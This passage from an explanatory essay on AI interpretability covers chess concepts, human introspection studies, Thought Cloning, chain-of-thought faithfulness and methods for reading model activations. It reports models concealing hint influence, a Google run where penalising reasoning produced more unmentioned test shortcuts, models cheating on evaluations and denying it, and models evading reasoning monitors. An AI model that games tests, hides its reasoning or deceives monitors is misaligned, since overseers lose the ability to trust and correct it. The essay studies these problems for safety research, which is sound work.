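| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the second round. The players may also have simply learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

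In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still come out ahead, which goes against what chess students learn about the queen's value. A grandmaster called an idea in another puzzle on the same concept "not natural".

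The study supports the last part of Olah's curve better than anyone has supported the middle. When asked where AlphaGo Zero, a related program for the board game Go, would fall on the curve, Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could grasp them with effort. The grandmasters roughly managed this, but they learned from examples, without being told what the concept was. The researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The players got better at anticipating AlphaZero even though nobody could put its reasons into words, and most people couldn't have learned to anticipate it at all.

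An alien concept can also distort the familiar ones around it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a model uses a concept missing from the human list, and that concept links the known ones in ways that can't all be true at once. Suppose a bank's network has learned to recognise seasonal workers and doesn't count a low January income against them. A banker without that concept would see low income count heavily against some applicants but not others, for no visible reason. Parisini and colleagues detected such conflicts in real language and image models, and adding the missing concept to a readable model brought it closer to the original. This is encouraging, though somebody still has to work out what the missing concept is.

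### Do people know their own reasons?

The argument for human-like machines depends on human reasoning being easy to follow, at least for the person doing it. Psychologists have doubted this since a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson. *Stranger than Fiction* describes how they asked shoppers to choose between four nightgowns or four pairs of nylon stockings. The stockings were identical. People strongly tended to choose the item furthest to the right, but when asked for their reasons, they didn't mention its position.

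Later experiments on "choice blindness" seemed even more damning. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had picked it. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the face they had not chosen had.

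If people invent reasons this easily, a machine that thinks like a person might do the same. But newer research suggests that people know themselves better than that. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs on a computer screen and measured how far people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise. The 41 participants mentioned only 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and their pupils had widened at those too. Most of those who never mentioned a swap thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, participants could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so they may really have missed some of them.

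Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested self-knowledge more precisely in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or traffic noise for the homes. The researchers calculated from these choices how much weight each person gave each factor, like the weights in the bank's formula, then asked people to report their own weights. The calculated and reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy were worse at estimating the weights, so participants weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

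Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the factors. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their method, such as weighing everything or looking at just the most important factor, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had also told them to pay attention to how they chose, which favoured self-knowledge. So people seem to know which factors mattered to them better than how they combined them. A machine with the same kind of self-knowledge could give useful answers about its reasons, but those answers would not be a record of its computation.

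### Questioning a mind and inspecting one

The human brain has human concepts and human computation by definition, yet it is still largely a black box to anyone who looks inside. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post, points out that humans easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. When a colleague makes a puzzling decision, people ask about it rather than scan the colleague's brain, which wouldn't help much.

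A machine with human concepts might be easier to talk to without being easier to inspect. People follow one another's reasoning mostly through conversation, and they can check what someone says against what that person does and what they know of that person's life. Language models can already answer questions and write out their reasoning, but what they write may not match the computation that produced their answers.

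With a machine, unlike a brain, researchers can record every activation, run exactly the same case again, and change a single number to see what happens. Olah believes that with enough effort they could turn a whole network into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, which runs to millions of lines. Programmers understand Linux by dividing it between them, with each relying on the others for the rest. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, proposed a strict test for such code, which is whether it can replace the original network without any loss of accuracy.

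Shared concepts would make a network easier to interpret, though researchers would still have to find where it represents each one. A researcher who finds the part that represents debt, for example, already has a word for it and some idea of what it should do.

### A human-like mind can deceive

People hide what they are thinking, sometimes for innocent reasons. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, ten participants never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. They were probably being cooperative, but a listener would have got a false account of their choice. A machine that closely copied human thinking could copy this behavior too, along with less innocent kinds of deception.

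Hubinger allows that a machine that thinks like a human may be easier to interpret. Olah, like Amodei, hopes that inspection will catch dangerous models before release. Hubinger adds that inspection works as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the inspection tools.

Human concepts might make a deceptive machine easier to catch, though. Researchers know what lying involves, so they could look for signs that a model represents one answer as true while giving another. An aim that no human has ever had would be harder to recognise. But developers could easily lose this advantage if they train a model until their tools no longer detect deception. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may be deceiving in ways the tools can't detect. Olah and colleagues gave a similar warning about training a model to look right in an interpretability tool.

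### Does thinking like a human hold a machine back?

AlphaZero's queen sacrifice suggests that human-like thinking could be a handicap. A program that followed the principles human players learn would have missed the move. If companies have to choose, many will pick a more capable machine over one that is easier to interpret.

Research on image recognition suggests that networks can be trained to group things more as people do. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that image networks handle closely related things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad categories. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. The researchers trained a model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to label many new examples, and adjusted other networks to fit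 those labels. Lizards then moved closer to other animals. On broad categories, the networks had agreed with the majority human choice between 36% and 57% of the time. This rose to between 66% and 69%, which is more often than people agree with one another.

The adjusted networks were also generally more accurate. The researchers tested them on ten sets of images, with only one labelled example of each category to learn from, and accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on photographs that networks usually misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

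People decide what counts as the right label for a picture, so a network that sorts pictures the way people do has an advantage. In chess the rules decide who wins, and human concepts help only as far as they are correct. Making a network think more like a human is therefore more likely to preserve or even improve its performance in tasks that depend on human categories and judgements. It could make performance much worse in areas like mathematics or drug design, where the best answer may be one that people wouldn't think of. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test whether people found the adjusted networks easier to interpret, and Zimmermann and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they would.

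### What a readable machine could still hide

A machine is easier to interpret if it uses the same concepts as people. Researchers can look for "debt" or "animal" in a network, but they have no name for whatever made AlphaZero move its bishop. However, the argument for human-like machines doesn't show that researchers could interpret everything in them, or that what they could interpret would be harmless.

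Suppose a bank's network uses income and missed payments as a banker would, and these two concepts account for 95 of every 100 decisions. The banker may feel that they understand the network, but it could be refusing loans to the other five applicants for a reason that nobody has looked for. Suppose instead that researchers can read everything in the network, and they discover that it charges more to people who seem unlikely to complain. Customers who learned of this would trust the network less, even though it uses only human concepts and they could easily follow every step.

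## Can an AI's thinking be read when it is written in human language?

One way to understand how an AI thinks might be to build one that puts its thoughts into words. Many AI systems now do this, but it is hard to tell whether the words describe how the system reached its answer.

### Thought Cloning

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) proposed a way to build a machine that thinks in human language. The machine would be trained on examples of people thinking aloud while they act, and would learn to imitate their thoughts as well as their actions.

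Their system has two parts, both neural networks. At each step, the first part takes in the task, what the machine has seen so far and its earlier thoughts, and produces a new thought in words. The second part takes in the task, the observations and the new thought, and chooses an action. Training adjusts both parts to reduce essentially this error:

error = −2 × log(probability of the demonstrator's thought) − log(probability of the demonstrator's action)

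This is the same kind of error that language models learn from, except that it covers actions too and gives the thoughts double weight.

Hu and Clune tested the system in BabyAI, a simulated grid of 27 by 27 squares divided into nine rooms. The system sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key.

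The demonstrations for this experiment came from a program that solves the missions with hand-written rules, not from people thinking aloud. The researchers used more rules to translate the program's internal state into phrases such as "open red door to explore". They produced a million demonstrations this way and added some random thoughts and actions to make them more realistic.

The trained system completed 96.2% of new missions, compared with 91.2% for a system that learned only from actions. Almost the same two-part design completed only 65.5% when trained without any thoughts, so the advantage didn't come from the design alone.

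The researchers then tested whether the thoughts could be used to make the machine safer. After training, they declared certain actions unsafe, such as touching anything red or picking up any ball, and stopped the machine whenever it stated in its thoughts that it would take one of them. This prevented almost all the unsafe actions without changing the machine's weights. It worked even when the machine's mission was to pick up an object it was forbidden to pick up.

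The thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find a fault. An early version would get stuck on a mistaken plan, in one case for more than 2,800 steps, and its thoughts showed that it never tried another idea. They realised that it had practised only with correct thoughts and had never learned to recover from a wrong one, so they changed the training.

These results come from a tiny world with a few kinds of object and thoughts built from templates. The second part of the system also receives the task and the observations directly, so the design doesn't force it to follow the thought. The first part is still a black box. From "Open red door to explore", a reader can learn what the machine is about to do, but not how the network chose that door. Hu and Clune warn that a machine trained on real people could also learn to give false but persuasive rationalisations.

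### How language models came to reason in writing

Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does with long division on paper. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

At first, users got models to write out their reasoning by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Companies then began training what they call reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, regardless of the steps in between. Through this training, R1 learned to express doubt, go back over its mistakes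 and compare strategies.

Reading a model's written reasoning seemed to open the black box for two reasons. First, a model often needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, today's models tend to write down all the critical steps when a problem is difficult. Second, if training doesn't judge the text, the model has no direct incentive to make it look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the text may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. The paper proposes using another AI system to read the text and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that this can catch cheating on programming tasks far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

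All this depends on faithfulness, which is how closely a stated explanation matches the process that produced the output.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test the faithfulness of a chain of thought by introducing an influence of their own and checking whether the text mentions it. They can't compare the text with a full account of the computation, because no such account exists. Chua and Evans gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If a model switched to D, another model judged whether the chain of thought gave the professor's opinion as a reason.

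DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Other hints were mentioned less often. When the researchers marked the right answers to some example questions with a black square and then put a square next to one option in the real question, R1 mentioned the square only 25% of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", models sometimes changed their answer but almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

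More recent models have done better, though the results vary a lot. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Hints in the text changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them:

faithfulness rate = 7,161 ÷ 10,276 ≈ 69.7%

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The type of hint also made a big difference:

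| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4 |

The models most often acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules, which is somewhat reassuring because those hints matter most for safety. But Young worded the hints more explicitly than earlier researchers had, and the last hint included an instruction to use the stolen answer, so that hint was hard to leave out.

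These percentages are approximate. A second way of judging the same texts gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The lowest figure in the table, for the hint about an earlier conversation, may also be too low. Models switched answers in only 650 of 5,976 cases (10.9%) when given that hint, and Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time without any hint. Some of the 650 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and for those, a chain of thought that didn't mention it would be accurate.

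People who read only the final answer learn much less. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress this information in their answers. That may be too strong, because the models were told to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most reasons.

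*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the effect of inserting thoughts into models' reasoning. After a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln", models tended to leave Lincoln out of their answers. The written reasoning therefore influences the output, which is necessary if people are to understand a model's thinking by reading it. But the models rarely disclosed the inserted thought's influence. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 35.3% of cases when the thought was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme.

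### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that no short text could mention everything that influences a network's answer, so researchers may be mistaking incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones.

They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the original text must have contributed to the first answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write more arguments for D, which then lead it to choose D.

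Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space.

However, this measure can make a model seem more open than it is. Suppose each chain of thought has a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is:

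1 − (7/8)^16 ≈ 0.88

Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has only the chain of thought that led to it, and in this example seven out of eight chains of thought don't mention the hint. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was a black square or a label in the data. The three models in the main experiments were small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights.

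Still, the distinction is fair. As with the bank's loan formula, an explanation can leave out most of the reasons for a decision and still be true and useful to the applicant. It is much less useful to an inspector checking whether the bank treats applicants fairly, because the inspector needs the reasons it leaves out.

### Carrying the one

Sometimes a model's explanation is wrong, not just incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They searched the model's activations, rather than its text, for features, which are patterns that stand for something recognisable.

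Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, because the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

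When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the researchers found no sign of it in the activations. They checked the activations for this conversation too and found the same two paths.

They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add by being rewarded for correct predictions, whatever steps produced them, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written. So the model gave the explanation a person would give, a little like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning where the stockings lay.

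The researchers also tested the last-digit path by interfering with it. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in certain journal references, where finding the year takes addition. For example, volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature controls the last digit.

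The method only examines a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example also doesn't show that chains of thought are generally false. Claude explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those words to work out the sum.

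### Penalising the text

Penalising a model when its chain of thought reveals cheating may only teach it to stop mentioning the cheating.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a test and loses half a point if its chain of thought mentions a shortcut, such as rewriting the test so that any program passes. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time and the shortcut always works. The average rewards are then:

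| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Training strengthens whatever behavior gets the most reward, which here is taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

In October 2026, Google described a small training run that had penalised a model's written reasoning in this way. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google published its findings alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The details come from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

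Over the course of training with a penalty that applied to the model's reasoning, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

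A rough calculation shows that the 61% fall could be misleading. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned, and the total then rose by 26% to 126. At the end, 46 would have gone unmentioned and 80 would have been mentioned. Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less.

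Developers may create similar pressure without trying to penalise shortcuts. Chua and Evans note that companies have often trained ordinary chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores the whole response, including any reasoning. They couldn't obtain the companies' reward models, so they had GPT-4o score responses. It gave higher scores to chains of thought that left out the hint, perhaps because a confident argument for D looks better than an admission that a professor suggested it. This may help explain why models without the reasoning training did so badly on the hint tests.

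Training can also make models more open about what influences their answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to acknowledge hints, then rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. Only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% when they skipped the first stage. The extra training mostly made the cheating visible rather than preventing it, which at least lets developers respond to it.

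### Is written reasoning becoming less useful?

According to thezvi's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training models against the systems that monitor their reasoning. The commentary also reports that the new model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

In early 2026, most models seemed to have little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their chain of thought. Models usually failed, even when they noticed their mistakes. OpenAI considered this encouraging, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either. But Cheng points out that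 one of Google's models was already much better than the others at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew because the test didn't exist when the model came out.

By December the outlook was worse. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected.

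Most chains of thought are still in ordinary language, but they may leave out more of what matters. As models improve, they can do more of the work in their activations without writing it down. They also vary in how much they write about each step. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online, and some wrote almost nothing about the step where they did it. When the researchers asked afterwards, in less than half of cases the models acknowledged that they had done something wrong.

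### What silence is worth

If a chain of thought describes a plan to cheat, people have good reason to investigate, even if the text leaves out much of the computation. It is harder to know what to conclude when the text mentions nothing suspicious. Suppose a model cheats in a share *c* of its tasks, leaves a share *s* of that cheating unmentioned, and never mentions cheating when it is honest. The chance that it cheated, given that its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, is:

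*c* × *s* ÷ (*c* × *s* + 1 − *c*)

If a model cheats in 10% of tasks and leaves 11.2% of that cheating unmentioned, the rate at the start of Google's training run, there is about a 1.2% chance that it cheated when its text mentions no cheating. With the 36.4% from the end of the run, the chance is about 3.9%. The text is useful in both cases, because the chance would be 10% for someone who hadn't read it. But text that mentions no cheating is about three times as likely to accompany cheating after the penalty as before it, and a reader can't tell from the text which situation applies.

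A model's written reasoning is most informative when a task is so hard that the model has to write down its steps to complete it. A long plan to break into a computer system, for example, would be difficult to carry out without leaving traces in the reasoning. But a model could be biased against some loan applicants without writing down any steps. It could lower their scores in its activations and then write a sensible paragraph about income and missed payments.

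The public can often follow a model's chain of thought easily, but readers can't check for themselves whether the text matches what the model computed. Anyone who learned addition at school can follow Claude's account of carrying the one and see that the arithmetic is correct, so they would have no reason to suspect that the model had added the numbers another way.

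## What have researchers found inside language models, and how human is it?

Since a model's written reasoning may not match its computation, researchers also try to read the computation directly. They can now identify some of the concepts a language model uses to reach an answer, and can change the answer by swapping one concept for another. Some of their findings resemble a leading theory of conscious thought in humans. But their methods detect only part of a model's computation and are sometimes wrong.

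### Looking for directions

At each token, every layer of a language model produces thousands of activations. Most methods for reading them assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights like the ones Schut and colleagues used to find new chess concepts in AlphaZero. The weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the concept is present.

The simplest way to find a direction is a linear probe, which Lomasov and colleagues used on another chess network. In a language model, the probe separates texts that involve a chosen concept from texts that don't. This takes little computation, but it only finds concepts that somebody thought to look for. It also shows only a correlation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe can recover information that a model encodes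 but doesn't use. For example, a probe might find an applicant's postcode in the bank network's activations even if the postcode has no effect on the loan decision.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them:

activations ≈ *a*₁ × direction 1 + *a*₂ × direction 2 + … (with nearly every *a* equal to zero)

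Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once. Afterwards, a person or another model names each direction by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Researchers use this method because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model has more features than units, so the features overlap and each unit helps represent many of them.

In 2023 and 2024 this looked like a way to list everything a model knows about. Many of the directions corresponded to recognisable concepts, places, grammatical patterns or behaviours that matter for safety. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders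 Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of intervention as the best available test, because if the explanation were wrong, the change it predicted would not have happened. They also note that each prompt takes a great deal of human work.

Researchers have since lowered their expectations of sparse autoencoders. These are trained to reconstruct a model's activations, whether or not anyone can make sense of the directions they find. The directions are named afterward, and the names can be wrong because a name may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the direction represents. The dictionary can also have gaps that are hard to predict. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are useful but "somewhat limited and flawed". Nanda thinks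 they find more of the important concepts than some newer tools do, but also many more unimportant ones.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers would need a dictionary less if individual units, usually called neurons, already stood for recognisable things. The superposition hypothesis implies that most neurons don't, but several researchers disputed this in 2026. In January, Arora and colleagues argued that neurons can be about as good a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model reaches an answer. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. He treated positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

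Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* then reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still have different meanings in different contexts. The word "bank", for example, can mean a lender or the side of a river, but it seldom means both in one sentence. A researcher who saw such a neuron become active would need the context to tell which meaning applied.

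If Cammarata is right, researchers may have spent years translating something that was already fairly easy to understand. They would still have to work out how a very large number of neurons combine, because a concept such as "spider" could involve many neurons even if each has a clear function.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Anthropic researchers introduced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a set of activations and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second, and measures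 success as:

share of variation recovered = 1 − (squared error of the recreated activations) ÷ (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. Before this training, the researchers teach both copies with summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 and helps the first copy write readable English. By the end of training, the score is between 0.6 and 0.8.

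In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with a word other than "rabbit", mostly "mouse" or "house".

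The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

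However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. They could check statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check statements about what the model believes that way.

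Šekrst and Geld object that training checks only whether a description identifies the activations, which a false description can do. A postman who knows the street can deliver a letter addressed to "the house with the red door" even if the owner has since painted the door blue. The rabbit experiment answers part of this objection, since editing the description changed what the model wrote, but it doesn't settle what the activations represent. That question is also disputed in another experiment, where the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activations to match, odd answers became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld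 reply that altering a representation of the instructions, or a mere inclination towards even numbers, could have the same effect.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test the descriptions in cases where the right answer is known. For example, they check whether a description reveals that a hint misled the model, or that the model made something up without saying so. All their scores improved early in training, but longer training made the descriptions worse on some tests, so a better copy of the activations doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Bazzani and Mossing also found ways to reduce the number of false claims.

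### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, gives a list of single words instead of sentences. It shows which words a model's activations would tend to make it say, now or later. Its core is an average:

*J*(*l*) = average over prompts and positions of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. It measures how much each number in the last layer changes for a very small change in each number at layer *l*. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts.

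Suppose slightly increasing one activation changes the final score for the word "spider" at a rate of 3 in one prompt, 1 in another, and −1 in a third. The average rate is (3 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1, so this activation tends to make the model output "spider". Averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from effects specific to a single prompt.

To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by *J*(*l*) and then apply the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token. They skip the layers in between. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and the lens shows the top few words. Each word has its own direction. "J-space" is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the patterns that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

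An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final answer from earlier layers. It predicts that answer better than the Jacobian lens does, but this makes it worse at showing how the model reaches it. On a question whose answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The lens also takes little data to build. Nanda's team built one for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, from just 25 short prompts.

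### Swapping a spider for an ant

The best-known experiment uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. After the swap, the model answered "6".

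Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals brought in a bit of "6" directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In a set of 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swaps produced the new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

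The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. For 90 such questions they built a probe for the hidden concept without using the lens, then split the probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variation. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as intended:

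| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60 |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61 |
| The part outside | 28 |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6 |

The last row suggests that even the outside part worked mostly by changing the J-space further on.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "France" for that of "China" in several prompts. Asked about the country's capital, language and continent, the model answered for China each time. One swap shouldn't have changed all the answers if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The method was less reliable across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, where it made the correct new answer the model's top choice in 76 (40%). At double strength, it succeeded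 in 101 (53%). Countries worked best and numbers worst, perhaps because the model's representation of a small number doesn't match the direction for the number word.

The lens can show several steps in a row. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order as the calculation moved through the layers. Some of the hidden words are in a different language from the text. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big". When they swapped "big" for "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

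Nanda finds the main result convincing, that models keep intermediate results in a shared store that the lens can partly read, but the replication on Qwen was mixed. The lens revealed hidden concepts in other languages, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't show that Qwen used the step. Nanda says the model may be weaker, the questions may be too easy, or the team may have made mistakes. In a new finding, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. When the researchers suppressed these tokens, Qwen was less likely to notice that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a pun.

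### What survives without the J-space

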